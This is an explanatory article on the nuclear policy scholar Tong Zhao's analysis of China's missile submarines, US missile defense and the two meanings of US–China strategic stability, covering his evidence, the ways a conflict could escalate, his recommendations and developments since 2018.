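# Tong Zhao on China's nuclear forces and US–China strategic stability

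## Who Tong Zhao is, how he works and the ideas he uses

Tong Zhao is a Chinese scholar of nuclear weapons policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He writes about China's nuclear forces, the American forces that worry Chinese planners, and how the two together could drive an arms race or lead to nuclear use in a crisis. He makes most of his argument in two long reports, one from 2018 on Chinese submarines that carry nuclear missiles and one from 2020 on American missile defense. In both, he mostly accepts that each government sincerely considers its own weapons defensive, and he asks why the result may still be dangerous.

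### Career and main works

Zhao has a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in international relations, both from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a doctorate in science, technology and international affairs from the Georgia Institute of Technology. His Carnegie Endowment staff profile, *Tong Zhao*, also says that he worked in the foreign affairs office of Beijing's city government. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, he held a nuclear security fellowship at Harvard before working at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing, now Carnegie China. *Tong Zhao Biography*, a page from the American research company NSI, lists both reports and gives Beijing as his base, which suggests he was still there after finishing them.

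He now works in Washington as a senior fellow with Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program and Carnegie China, and had the same title when his major paper came out in September 2026. He also has a nonresident post at Princeton and helps edit *Science & Global Security*, a technical arms control journal. His mixed training shows in how he moves between kinds of evidence. He will go through a colleague's estimate of submarine noise, point out that it depends on an assumed speed of 4 to 8 knots, and a few paragraphs later weigh what a Chinese admiral said on television.

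His main publications, in order:

- The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018), which grew partly out of an essay he published in 2016, is his study of the missile submarines. He argues that they could raise the risk of war and of arms racing even though China builds them to protect its ability to retaliate.
- Zhao (2020), in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, traces the quarrel over American interceptors to ambiguities on both sides about what the weapons can do and what they are for.
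- Zhao (2022), in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, makes the case for talks about mutual vulnerability, the condition in which neither country can escape the other's retaliation.
- Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, explains the growth of the arsenal mainly by politics at the top of the Chinese state. He took up the same subject in *Foreign Affairs*, in *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion*.
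- Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, goes through six areas of dispute between China and the United States and its allies, with recommendations for each.
- Zhao (2026), in *Can China Turn Its Small Modular Reactor Ambitions into Commercial Reality?*, turns to civil nuclear power, which he also covers.

### Two meanings of strategic stability

The central concept in the 2018 report is strategic stability. Zhao notes that the term comes from Western strategic thought and that authors define it differently, so he gives his own two-part definition. Crisis stability exists when there is little risk that a peacetime incident will accidentally set off a military crisis, and when a country has no incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a conventional crisis. Arms race stability exists when a country has no incentive to build up its nuclear forces or the conventional forces that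 support them. In theory, nuclear weapons that an enemy cannot find and destroy support both kinds of stability, because their owner need not fear losing them and so has no reason to fire them early or build spares.

This is wider than the usual meaning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* gives the traditional definition, in which neither of two nuclear-armed states has an incentive to strike first because each is sure that both could retaliate with devastating effect. Under that definition, a missile submarine that can survive an attack almost automatically adds to stability. Under Zhao's it may not, because he also counts the warships that China buys to guard the submarine and the chance that one of them collides with an American ship. Some of his gloomier conclusions depend on using the wider definition, so a reader who prefers the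 narrow one can accept all his facts and still see less instability.

Chinese usage has traditionally been broader still. In *Tides of Change* Zhao says the term refers to a general state of balance between countries in security, military power, alliance relations and economic strength. He thinks this abstract definition is partly why Chinese analysts long failed to examine closely how their own new weapons might affect crises and arms races. He also attributes this failure to their habit of judging a weapon by the intentions behind it. Chinese experts were confident that China meant no aggression, so they seldom realised that foreigners might see the submarine programme differently. When they did apply the Western concept, they generally concluded that the submarines were stabilising because they secured mutual vulnerability with the United States. Zhao considers this true under certain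 conditions but too simple.

By 2024 Zhao had stopped using the term "strategic stability" because it caused too much confusion. In *Political Drivers* he writes that many Chinese nuclear experts had largely accepted the Western term, but China's political leaders never had. For the leaders, a stable relationship means first of all that Washington accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists peacefully with China and respects what Beijing calls its core interests. Zhao calls this "political stability" and uses "nuclear stability" for the narrow sense, which covers crisis stability and arms race stability. The confusion had already hindered diplomacy. In November 2021, according to the American account, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to look at starting a discussion on strategic stability, but nearly three years later official talks had made little progress.

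Events in 2026 supported him on this point. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that the two governments define it differently. *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, defines it as "cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences, and promises of peace", then discusses trade and artificial intelligence without mentioning nuclear weapons. *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026), an essay in the state magazine Beijing Review, lists what the phrase should cover. The list includes Taiwan, political security, military contacts and people-to-people exchange,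 but not nuclear forces. American officials who take the phrase to mean talks about warheads are therefore misreading China's use of it.

### Second strike, counterforce and no first use

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike threatens that ability by trying to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. American strategists use two related terms that Chinese readers know well. Nuclear primacy is the ability to disarm an adversary's nuclear forces, and damage limitation means reducing harm to oneself by limiting the adversary's retaliation. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao writes that American debates about nuclear primacy and official emphasis on damage limitation have strengthened a Chinese conviction that the US nuclear posture is designed for fighting a nuclear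 war.

A rough calculation shows why having a small nuclear arsenal makes a country nervous. Chinese naval experts whom Zhao cites in *Tides of Change* estimated in 2011 that a nuclear first strike would leave China with only 5 to 10 percent of its land- and aircraft-based nuclear weapons. In 2018 China had about fifty-two land-based launchers for missiles that could reach the continental United States. At that survival rate, roughly three to five of those missiles would remain. As Zhao notes, naval experts have an interest in making land-based missiles look vulnerable, so the percentage may be too low. But if these numbers are even roughly right, even a modest American missile defense looks alarming from Beijing, because it would have to stop only the few surviving missiles.

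China's policy of no first use makes the problem worse. The government has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and a state that keeps such a promise can deter a nuclear attack only with the weapons that would survive it. The United States makes no equivalent pledge and keeps the option of first use for extreme circumstances that threaten its own vital interests or those of its allies. Zhao writes in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that American strategists tend to doubt the Chinese promise and to expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war.

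Zhao describes much of this as a security dilemma, in which one side takes a step to protect itself, the other sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Missile defense is his standard example. The United States says its interceptors in Alaska and California are there to stop missiles from states such as North Korea. Chinese planners worry that the same interceptors could stop China's retaliation after an American first strike, so they improve their nuclear forces. American officials then wonder whether the improvements serve some larger ambition. This can happen even when both sides are honest about their intentions. *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay in a Brookings series on Chinese strategic narratives, describes experts in both countries as highly sensitive to changes in the other's policies and technologies but less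 sensitive to changes in their own, which keeps the cycle going.

### China's nuclear posture in 2018

China's nuclear force has changed a good deal since the 2018 report. In it, Zhao used an estimate of around 206 warheads, excluding those for submarine missiles. In the lecture slides *Chinese Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) puts the arsenal at about 200 weapons "for decades" and recalls the official description of it as "lean and effective". *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates approximately 600.

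China showed restraint in how it stored and controlled its nuclear weapons, as well as in how many it had. Outside analysts believed that in peacetime it kept the warheads for its land-based missiles apart from the missiles, so that nobody could launch one quickly, by accident or on purpose. In its 2013 defence white paper, the government described a "moderate level" of readiness, which it would raise if China faced a nuclear threat. All nuclear forces answered directly to the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, and the individual services had no authority to issue launch orders in peacetime.

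Submarines are hard to fit into such a system. A submarine at sea cannot easily collect its warheads from a depot during a crisis, and its commander is hard to reach by radio when it is under water. Zhao acknowledges that he could not establish whether Chinese submarines carried nuclear warheads on patrol in 2018.

### What his evidence can show

Because the programme is so secret, much of the work in *Tides of Change* is close reading of open sources, many of them in Chinese. Zhao reads the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, and enthusiast magazines such as *Ordnance Knowledge* and *Modern Ships*. He reads military textbooks and government white papers, and checks them against the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress and American naval intelligence. He also draws on a workshop that his centre held in February 2015 for military and civilian experts, private talks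 with American and British specialists, and help from Chinese and foreign experts, most of whom he does not name.

Zhao sometimes has to rely on thin evidence, and two of his inferences are sensible but could be wrong. In September 2015 the *PLA Daily* reported that a submarine crew on Hainan Island had received a high military medal, and many analysts concluded that the crew had completed the first successful patrol by one of China's newer missile submarines. But the following April the Pentagon wrote that China would probably conduct its first such patrol some time in 2016. Zhao reports both and suggests that the two countries may define a patrol differently. The other inference is about who ran the submarine missiles. The 2013 white paper did not include them in its list of the missile families that belonged to China's land-based missile force, so Zhao inferred that the navy was in charge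 of them.

This kind of evidence is good for finding out how Chinese experts argue, and Zhao uses it well against foreign guesswork. Some American analysts had suggested that China might flaunt its missile submarines in a crisis to draw American attack submarines away from the aircraft carriers they protect. Zhao found no serious discussion of the idea in Chinese policy writing and set it aside. He similarly discounted the theory that the submarines are meant for India, since Chinese authors rarely raise it, even in publications not intended for foreigners. But an idea's absence from magazines is weaker evidence about what leaders intend. Zhao half concedes this in the Indian case, noting that a government with such a plan would have no need to announce it.

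He acknowledges the limits of his evidence in other places too. He does not discuss how the navy and the missile force would coordinate their targets in wartime, citing a "lack of authoritative information". He writes that one reported tactic for slipping submarines into the Pacific is "impossible to verify". Most important, he is unsure whether a clear strategic goal has guided the submarine programme or whether money and bureaucratic interest have driven it. This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the opening of the same report, where he states without qualification that Beijing's goal is "limited and defensive". The body of the report supports the more modest claim that Chinese experts sincerely describe the goal that way.

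The missile defense study has the same problem. In *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap*, Zhao writes that Chinese officials seldom explain their worries in detail, and that Chinese analysts can contradict one another or get the technology wrong. An American reader therefore cannot easily tell which argument is the government's.

China's nuclear buildup severely tested Zhao's method. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered large new fields of missile silos in China, senior Chinese experts, including leading military ones, were arguing that the country's deterrent remained largely credible. Zhao concludes in *Political Drivers* that many of them neither saw the expansion coming nor understood its military purpose afterwards. Xi's concentration of power had sidelined the traditional nuclear experts in a more closed and secretive system. The earlier reports had drawn on the writings and workshop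 remarks of experts like these, who had told Zhao accurately what they thought but had not made the decision to expand.

He responded by reading Xi's speeches to the missile forces and party resolutions more closely, looking for small changes of wording from one document to the next. These sources bring him closer to the decision-makers' thinking but don't show their private discussions. In the abstract of a talk the same year, *Political drivers of China's nuclear buildup*, Zhao (2024) says that outside analysts do not yet understand China's internal decision-making well. He is similarly careful about Xi, writing that Xi "likely believes" a formidable arsenal changes how Americans see the balance of power, and "appears to reason" that rivals who think China's rise inevitable will stop resisting it.

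## How missile submarines could start or widen a conflict

Zhao bases the argument of *Tides of Change* on an estimate by Chinese naval experts that up to 90 percent of the country's nuclear weapons at sea might survive a first strike, compared with only 5 to 10 percent of its other nuclear weapons. But the submarines China had in 2018 were noisy, and their missiles could not reach the continental United States from home waters. The navy therefore had to guard the submarines with other ships and aircraft, or send them through straits that the United States and its allies watch closely. Either way, Chinese nuclear weapons would encounter foreign warships, which could not happen when all of those weapons were on land in China.

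China's leaders decided to build missile submarines in 1958, six years before their first nuclear test, when their armed forces lacked basic equipment. Zhao takes this as a sign that they were following the great powers' example as well as seeking a nuclear force that could survive an attack. If prestige still drives the programme, American restraint will do less to slow it than he hopes.

### A noisy boat with a short reach

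In 2018 China's fleet had four Type 094 submarines, each with twelve tubes for the JL-2 missile, which had a range of 7,200 kilometres. The US Office of Naval Intelligence had judged the Type 094 noisier than the Delta III, a Soviet design from the 1970s. Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, estimated the Type 094's low-frequency noise and concluded that the submarine was too loud to survive.

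Zhao thinks Wu may have underestimated how easily the boat can be detected. Wu compared the boat's noise with the background noise of the northern South China Sea. The deep ocean is usually quieter, so a listener there could hear the same boat from much further away. Wu also assumed a very slow patrol speed. Some Chinese experts say that missile submarines cruise at 15 or 16 knots, well above the 8 to 10 knots at which collapsing bubbles around the propeller add to the noise. Later boats of the class may be quieter, but the large missile compartment and the many flood openings in the casing limit how quiet engineers can make them.

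A navy can protect its missile submarines by keeping them in a bastion, a stretch of coastal water covered by friendly forces. The Soviet Union did this from the mid-1970s. Parts of the South China Sea are deep enough for a Chinese bastion, and layers of different temperature and salinity there block sound. But the Soviet bastions lay in seas that few others used, while the South China Sea carries about a third of the world's shipping and several states claim parts of it. American and allied supply routes also run through it, so US attack submarines would probably enter in a war even if Washington had no interest in the missile submarines. Background noise there would help hide both Chinese and American submarines.

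A bastion also requires sea control, the ability to keep the water safe for one's own vessels. China had mostly bought weapons for sea denial, which only makes the water dangerous for enemy vessels.

From a bastion, a protected patrol area near home, the JL-2 missile could have hit Guam and perhaps Hawaii, but not the continental United States, however well China defended the area. Zhao expects that in a serious crisis China might well send its missile submarines out through the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the northern Philippines. Only a few channels lead through the chain, and the submarines could be detected on the way. In January 2018 Japan reportedly detected a submerged Type 093 attack submarine near the disputed Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands, and the Type 093 may be about as noisy as the Type 094 missile submarine. China would therefore be exposing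 its missile submarines to detection when it most feared losing them.

### How many ships it would take

Based on Cold War experience, American analysts assume that the US Navy must own five attack submarines for each missile submarine it wants to follow, because the others will be in transit, training or maintenance while one follows it. Most experts expected China to keep one to three missile submarines at sea. Following them all would take 5 to 15 attack submarines, or between a tenth and a third of the Navy's earlier goal of 48. The Navy raised that goal to 66 in 2016, but according to the projections Zhao used, it would struggle to reach 66 before 2047 and even to keep 48 between 2025 and 2031.

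The figure of five holds only if an American submarine picks up its target at or near the port. Owen Cote, an American expert on anti-submarine warfare, records several Cold War incidents in which the entire Navy had to deploy to find one Soviet boat. But aircraft and surface ships can share the work, and in a crisis the Navy could pull submarines off other duties.

The equivalent estimate for China rests on a weaker source, a 2015 Hunan television programme. Chinese analysts on the programme envisaged two escort groups, one near the Okinawa Trough and one in the western Pacific, each with at least four destroyers or frigates. If only a third of such ships are on patrol at any time, China needs 24 to keep eight on patrol. In 2018 it had 28 destroyers and 51 frigates, so escort duty would occupy about 30 percent of them.

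But the one-third rule describes peacetime rotation, and a navy can send more of its ships to sea in a crisis, when these escorts would be needed. Zhao allows for such a surge by the United States but does not apply the same reasoning to China. On the other hand, the 24 ships do not include the forces needed to protect the escorts. The estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, and it supports his point about arms races. Guarding a few submarines could occupy a sizeable part of a navy, and China's neighbours would see the extra warships but might not believe that they were there to guard submarines.

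### How an encounter could escalate

Naval planners distinguish strategic anti-submarine warfare, which deliberately tracks or attacks missile submarines, from tactical anti-submarine warfare, which targets other submarines. The two are hard to tell apart under water. Chinese missile and attack submarines share the base near Sanya on Hainan Island, and a captain who meets an unknown submarine in wartime is unlikely to stop to work out what it carries. The US Navy could therefore sink part of China's nuclear deterrent while defending an aircraft carrier. Chinese officers could also see a hunt for attack submarines and wrongly conclude that a campaign against their missile submarines had begun.

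Some Chinese commentators have proposed putting conventional anti-ship missiles on missile submarines, or nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines, which would make the confusion worse. This is entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces so that an attack on one may hit the other. Zhao traces part of the enthusiasm to an official military newspaper, which wrongly reported in 2016 that America's next missile submarine could carry conventional missiles, drones and interceptors. There was no evidence of any such plan. None of the Chinese proposals had become policy when he wrote.

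Zhao thinks China's missile and attack submarines probably already share some communications systems. In 2009 China reportedly completed its first super-low-frequency station for reaching submerged submarines. If the United States struck a shared transmitter to cripple the attack submarines, it would also cut off the missile submarines, and Beijing might conclude that a disarming strike was coming. The United States did look for ways during the Cold War to stop launch orders from reaching Soviet submarines. Zhao also cites a Chinese report of American aircraft jamming a nuclear submarine during an exercise in the Yellow Sea. The incident is undated and the web page has since disappeared, so the report is better evidence of what Chinese readers believe than of what happened.

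A government that expects to lose contact with its submarines has reason to decide in advance what their crews may do. American crews cannot launch without a code that comes with the president's order. British captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if prescribed tests convince them that Britain no longer exists, and which may leave the decision to them. Zhao worries that fear of jamming could push China to delegate authority to its crews, though he presents this only as a possibility. Jamming in a later war would then isolate crews who had permission to act alone.

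If an American torpedo sank a Chinese missile submarine, it would strain China's no-first-use pledge. The pledge rules out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, even one that destroys nuclear weapons, and Zhao thinks Beijing knows that this encourages enemies to trail its submarines. Hinting at exceptions might not help, because an enemy who believed that a cornered submarine might fire would have a stronger reason to sink it early. By 2018, China had given no sign of reconsidering the pledge because of its submarines, though some Chinese experts were debating whether it should still apply after a conventional strike on land-based nuclear missiles.

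Underwater drones create a similar problem in peacetime. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the US ship operating it protested nearby. Some Chinese analysts later argued that China was protecting its missile submarines. The agreed rules for chance encounters at sea rely on lights, flags, sound signals and radio, few of which work with a drone. A Chinese officer who finds one near a missile submarine cannot ask what it is doing, so he must either leave it alone or use force. The United States may also send a drone closer to Chinese submarines than it would send a crew.

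China returned that drone within days. In 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, whose crew responded with water cannon, and Chinese fighters have since flown dangerously close to American patrol aircraft. None of these incidents led to shooting. Zhao shows convincingly how one step could lead to the next, but he does not estimate how likely any step is. The record so far suggests that peacetime incidents tend to stay small, but it is much less reassuring about what would happen once a war had begun.

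### The case for hunting the submarines

Some Americans would accept these risks. James Fanell, a retired captain and former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, told a House committee in 2018 that the Navy must follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it if it tries to fire at the United States. Christopher McConnaughy argued in 2005 that the United States should be able to destroy the boats before they launch their missiles, because missiles are so hard to intercept afterwards. Another argument is that threatening the missile submarines would force China to keep attack submarines back to guard them, away from American ships.

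This camp has a precedent in the Cold War, when the US Navy trailed Soviet missile submarines with some success. Zhao responds by citing the political scientist Barry Posen, who studied those operations and concluded that they needed political management to avoid a catastrophe.

In 2018, China's missile submarines carried 48 of the roughly 100 Chinese launchers that could threaten the continental United States. China has since built large new fields of missile silos, so sinking the submarines now would leave it with far more missiles on land than in 2018. That weakens the case for hunting them. It also somewhat weakens Zhao's warning, because a government with many other missiles has less reason to panic over losing one submarine.

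### What Zhao recommends, and the objections

Zhao wants American political leaders to renounce strategic anti-submarine warfare against China, publicly if possible and privately if not. He suspects that the Navy may be following its Cold War habits because nobody has told it to stop. But if Washington admits that it cannot escape Chinese retaliation, its allies Japan and South Korea may doubt that it would risk its own cities for them. As a fallback, Zhao suggests that Washington only acknowledge that China's sea-based missiles contribute to stability, as it has long said its own do.

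Zhao would back the promise with changes in how the Navy operates. It would avoid large anti-submarine deployments in the South China Sea when it has no carriers or other valuable ships there to protect. It would also not interfere with the missile submarines' communications, even though this would benefit attack submarines on the same network.

But Beijing could not check whether the Navy was keeping the pledge, because an American submarine looking for Chinese attack submarines behaves in much the same way whether or not a president has renounced hunting missile submarines. The pledge would therefore work only to the extent that Beijing already trusted Washington, and Zhao considers formal arms control unrealistic here partly because the two sides distrust each other. He claims only that a pledge would ease Chinese fears and give China a reason to avoid riskier practices.

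Zhao's advice to China does not depend on an American promise. He considers four or five boats enough, with spare crews and a shipbuilding industry ready to respond if the threat grows. He would keep conventional weapons off the boats and give them at least one communications system of their own. He also wants China to explicitly rule out nuclear attacks on Japan and South Korea. He sees no need for continuous patrols because he does not consider a nuclear attack without warning realistic. The boats could go out occasionally, sometimes without warheads or even missiles, as long as outsiders could not tell which were armed.

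The usual objection to keeping boats in port is that they must sail when a crisis comes, which an adversary may read as preparation for an attack. Zhao proposes making peacetime patrols irregular, so that no departure stands out, and hiding departures in a crisis. The Hainan base reportedly has underwater exits for this purpose. Concealment is the weakest part of his advice, because by his own account the boats are easy to hear, and a tunnel would not hide them once they were at sea. Continuous patrols would cost more and keep more weapons at sea, but they would make a rush out of port less necessary.

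For encounters at sea, Zhao wants the US and Chinese militaries to improve on their 2014 and 2015 agreements, in which they promised to avoid "aerobatics" and "unsafe approach" without defining either. He also wants them to settle the legal status of drones before either deploys them in large numbers.

### The submarine force since 2018

China has gone beyond the fleet Zhao recommended. Admiral Sam Paparo, then head of the US Pacific Fleet, told reporters that all six Type 094 submarines carried a newer missile, the JL-3, according to Shephard Media's *Secretive China enhances its SSBN fleet and weaponry*. In its 2022 report to Congress, the Pentagon judged that the boats had probably begun near-continuous patrols, which Zhao had advised against. Such judgements can still stand if later Pentagon reports omit them, since the newest edition concentrates on new information, as Korda (2026) explains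 in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*.

The JL-3 may extend the reach of China's submarines less than its reputation suggests. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The Chinese military expert Zhang Junshe identified it as the type China paraded in September 2025, presumably the JL-3, and put its range at probably more than 8,000 kilometres (Guo and Liang 2026, *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*). The shortest path from Hainan to Seattle is about 11,000 kilometres. From the Bohai Sea in the north it is about 8,600, but the Bohai is very shallow. Unless the missile flies much further than 8,000 kilometres, a submarine in the South China Sea still cannot hit the continental United States and would be under pressure to break out of that sea in a crisis. A range well above 11,000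 kilometres would remove most of that pressure and make guarding the bastion more important.

The navy described the launch as routine annual training and said it had notified the countries concerned (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*). Several governments in the region condemned it anyway (Hill, 2026, *China test launches strategic SLBM*). Zhao told the *South China Morning Post* that it looked more like strategic signalling than a technical experiment. *What does China's submarine missile test mean for its nuclear triad expansion?* (Wang, 2026) calls it the first known test of its kind since 1982. That is hard to reconcile with *Tides of Change*, in which Zhao mentions a Hainan crew that reportedly received an award in 2013 for test-firing the JL-2. In 2018 Zhao had asked China for openness that would reassure its neighbours, which is different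 from the openness of a missile launch.

It is still unclear which submarine launched the missile in July. In October 2026 Xinhua wrote that China's nuclear submarines were now in their third generation and had successfully tested a strategic missile. ChinaTechNews's *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to test-fire missile* (2026) treats this as confirmation that a third-generation boat made the launch. In Sputnik's *中國官媒首曝第三代長征核潛艇試射戰略導彈* (2026), analysts infer that it was the Type 096, the long-awaited successor to the Type 094. But Xinhua was referring to China's nuclear submarines as a group, so its wording also fits a launch from an older boat. Beijing has confirmed only the Type 095, an attack submarine.

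The Type 095 attack submarine is relevant because of how quiet it may be. *Satellite image confirms pumpjet propulsor on China's Type 095 SSN* (Rahmat 2026) reports the clearest evidence yet that it uses a pump-jet, a shrouded propulsion system that can be quieter than an open propeller. *China's new nuclear submarine breaks cover amid shipbuilding spree* (Arthur 2026) reports that American submarines are still thought to be better. If the Type 096 is also much quieter than its predecessor, it will need fewer escorts and could patrol the open Pacific alone. The first step in Zhao's chain of events would then be less likely, but communications would become harder as the boats moved further from home, so launch authority would matter more.

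China has also caught up in underwater drones, where its own experts described a wide gap with the United States as late as 2012. *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that China now has a second mothership for these drones. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton has identified an uncrewed submersible under test with at least eight missile tubes, according to *China Tests Unique Trimaran Submersible With 16 Missile Tubes* (Fox and Lion, 2026). Nobody outside China has confirmed what missiles it would carry, so American officers may soon face the uncertainty that Zhao described for Chinese officers in 2018.

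Diplomacy has moved more slowly. The two militaries resumed their talks on safety at sea in 2024, after a break that began in 2020 or earlier. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) promises wider military contacts on strategic stability and on avoiding clashes, a much smaller step than giving up strategic anti-submarine warfare. It also says that China cancels such contacts to punish the United States when relations sour, so the talks may be unavailable after a submarine incident, when they would be most useful.

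## Why the two countries disagree about US missile defense

Missile submarines give China one way around American missile defenses, because they can fire from directions that the interceptors cover less well. In *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap*, Zhao argues that the two governments sincerely disagree about what the defenses are for, which he calls a perception gap. American officials think they have made their limited aims clear, while Chinese officials suspect an unannounced plan to expand the defenses step by step until they could stop any Chinese retaliation. Xi Jinping has voiced this complaint several times.

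According to Zhao, the disagreement persists because three things are unclear: what exactly China fears, what the American systems can do and are meant to do, and what China wants from its countermeasures. He doesn't expect better information to end the rivalry. But some of the disagreement is about radar ranges and interceptor speeds, which experts can check even when their governments distrust each other.

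### What China fears

In the mid-1980s China had about 240 nuclear weapons, while the United States had more than 23,000 and the Soviet Union more than 39,000. China relied on a few liquid-fuelled missiles in silos to deter either of them. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University found that Chinese leaders still thought this was enough, because no enemy could be certain of destroying every missile. By 2020 China had about 320 weapons and the United States about 3,800, yet Chinese experts seemed no more confident than before.

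American missile defense may explain part of China's nuclear buildup. Zhao also mentions better American surveillance, more accurate American warheads, worse relations, larger Chinese budgets, more elaborate Chinese war plans, and the wish for a force that befits a great power. He cannot say how much each factor matters. He also asks how much China's sense of insecurity would change if Washington met all of Beijing's concerns about missile defense, and leaves the question open. If it would change little, settling the dispute would do little to slow the buildup.

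Chinese writers also mix several complaints about missile defense. One is about homeland missile defense, which Zhao calls strategic missile defense and which protects US territory from long-range missiles. Another is about theater missile defense, which protects bases and allies in a region from shorter-range missiles. China relies on more than a thousand conventional missiles to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, and Washington openly says it wants to be able to shoot them down. Some Chinese experts may mind this more than any threat to China's nuclear force.

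Chinese experts also disagree about the economics of missile defense. Some warn that Washington wants to lure China into a ruinous arms race, as they believe it did with the Soviet Union. That strategy would work only if interceptors cost less than the missiles needed to beat them. Others say the extra missiles cost less, in which case the arms race would ruin the United States instead.

China also has not said how many warheads it must be able to land on the United States to deter an attack. Mao reportedly thought several would be enough, perhaps six. Chinese scholars have since suggested anything from one to far more than ten. Without a number, even a sympathetic American official cannot work out how many interceptors would undermine China's deterrent.

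### Four ways a nuclear exchange could go

Chinese experts mostly discuss one case, in which the United States launches a full nuclear first strike and China fires all its remaining nuclear weapons. Zhao adds three more, in which the US strike, the Chinese response, or both are limited. He assumes in all four that the United States uses nuclear weapons first, because China has promised not to.

| | China fires all its remaining missiles | China fires only a few |
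|---|---|---|
| **Full US strike** | Defenses matter if few missiles survive | Defenses matter more |
| **Limited US strike** | Defenses matter little, since most missiles survive | Defenses matter a good deal |

The number of missiles China fires matters so much because the defender can aim several interceptors at each one. Zhao gives no figures for this, so the following example is this report's own. Suppose that each of the 44 American interceptors has an independent 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and that China uses no decoys. If China fires five warheads, the United States can aim eight interceptors at each. Each warhead then has about a 0.4 percent chance of surviving, so an average of about 0.02 warheads get through. If China fires 60 warheads, the United States can aim at only 44 of them and destroys an average of 22, so about 38 get through.

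Treating the shots as independent overstates how well the defense would work. If a good decoy or a design fault made all eight shots at a warhead succeed or fail together, 2.5 of the five warheads would get through on average, though a Chinese planner could not count on that.

A Chinese leader who wanted to answer one American nuclear strike with a handful of missiles might therefore expect none of them to arrive, and might fire far more to be sure that some would. Zhao thinks this should worry Americans as well, because their defenses could take away the Chinese response most likely to keep a nuclear war small. China's new silos help with all-out retaliation, but a limited strike of five warheads would still face the same 44 interceptors, however many missiles stayed at home. China now has enough missiles to send a larger "limited" salvo, though Washington might not recognise it as limited.

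Zhao considers a regional exchange more likely than an attack on either homeland, at least at first. Theater defenses have also done better in tests than homeland defenses. China had only dozens of nuclear-capable theater missiles in 2020, so a defense that could handle its thousand or more conventional missiles could also handle the nuclear-capable ones. Chinese experts have written surprisingly little about this. One reason may be that the likely targets include American bases in Japan and South Korea, and China has promised never to use nuclear weapons against states without them.

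### What each side's weapons are for

The Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review said that homeland defenses were for "rogue states", meaning North Korea and Iran, and that the United States relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. But at the review's launch, President Trump said the aim was to destroy any missile fired at the United States, "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". Most Chinese experts assumed he was reading a prepared text. They also tend to attribute American restraint to cost and technical difficulty. Zhao found hardly any who doubted that Washington would build a shield against China if it could.

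Even a sincere American government would find it hard to prove that its missile defenses are meant for North Korea and not China. American planners appear to assume that they need four interceptors for each incoming missile, so 44 interceptors could deal with eleven, about the number of long-range missiles North Korea was thought to have. China might have that many or fewer left after an American first strike, and missiles from both countries would fly to the United States along similar paths. An American general argued in 2000 that China had nothing to fear because its decoys were too good for the interceptors. Zhao answers that North Korea will probably get better decoys too, and the United States will then have to learn to defeat them.

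The line between theater and homeland defense is also hard to draw. In the 1990s American and Russian negotiators reached some agreement that interceptors with a top speed below 3 kilometres per second were theater weapons, but they never agreed about those between 3 and 7. The SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-based American interceptor, reaches about 5. Better sensors blur the line further by allowing an interceptor to launch earlier and so defend a larger area.

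China's countermeasures are just as hard for Washington to interpret. Many Chinese experts favour what they call "system penetration", which means attacking every part of a missile defense network, including its satellites, radars and command links. Zhao could not establish whether this was official policy. System penetration would require anti-satellite, cyber and precision-strike weapons that would be useful in almost any war with the United States, so American analysts cannot tell whether China wants them to preserve its deterrent or to win a broader military competition. China has also not said publicly what level of countermeasures would be enough, so it can justify nearly any new missile as a response to missile defense.

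A more immediate danger of the strategy involves Taiwan's large early-warning radar. The radar would detect Chinese conventional missiles, and a senior Taiwanese lawmaker has said that the United States receives its data. James Acton, Zhao's colleague at Carnegie, has pointed out that it could also help detect Chinese nuclear missiles headed for the United States. If China bombed the radar to win a conventional war over Taiwan, Washington might think a nuclear attack was coming and consider striking first.

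### The quarrel over a radar in South Korea

The American decision in 2016 to put a THAAD battery in South Korea badly damaged China's relations with both countries. THAAD is a theater system that intercepts missiles near the end of their flight, and it comes with a powerful radar, the AN/TPY-2. Some Chinese experts claimed that the radar could track all air traffic over eastern China in real time, including the take-offs and landings of civilian aircraft. Others wrote that its range extended to Central Asia.

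Zhao makes three technical objections. The radar's range is too short to detect something as small as a warhead over the Chinese interior. The curvature of the Earth hides aircraft from the radar even over most of eastern China. And if the radar did pick up some flights, there is no evidence that it would add much to what American and allied satellites and air-defense radars already detect.

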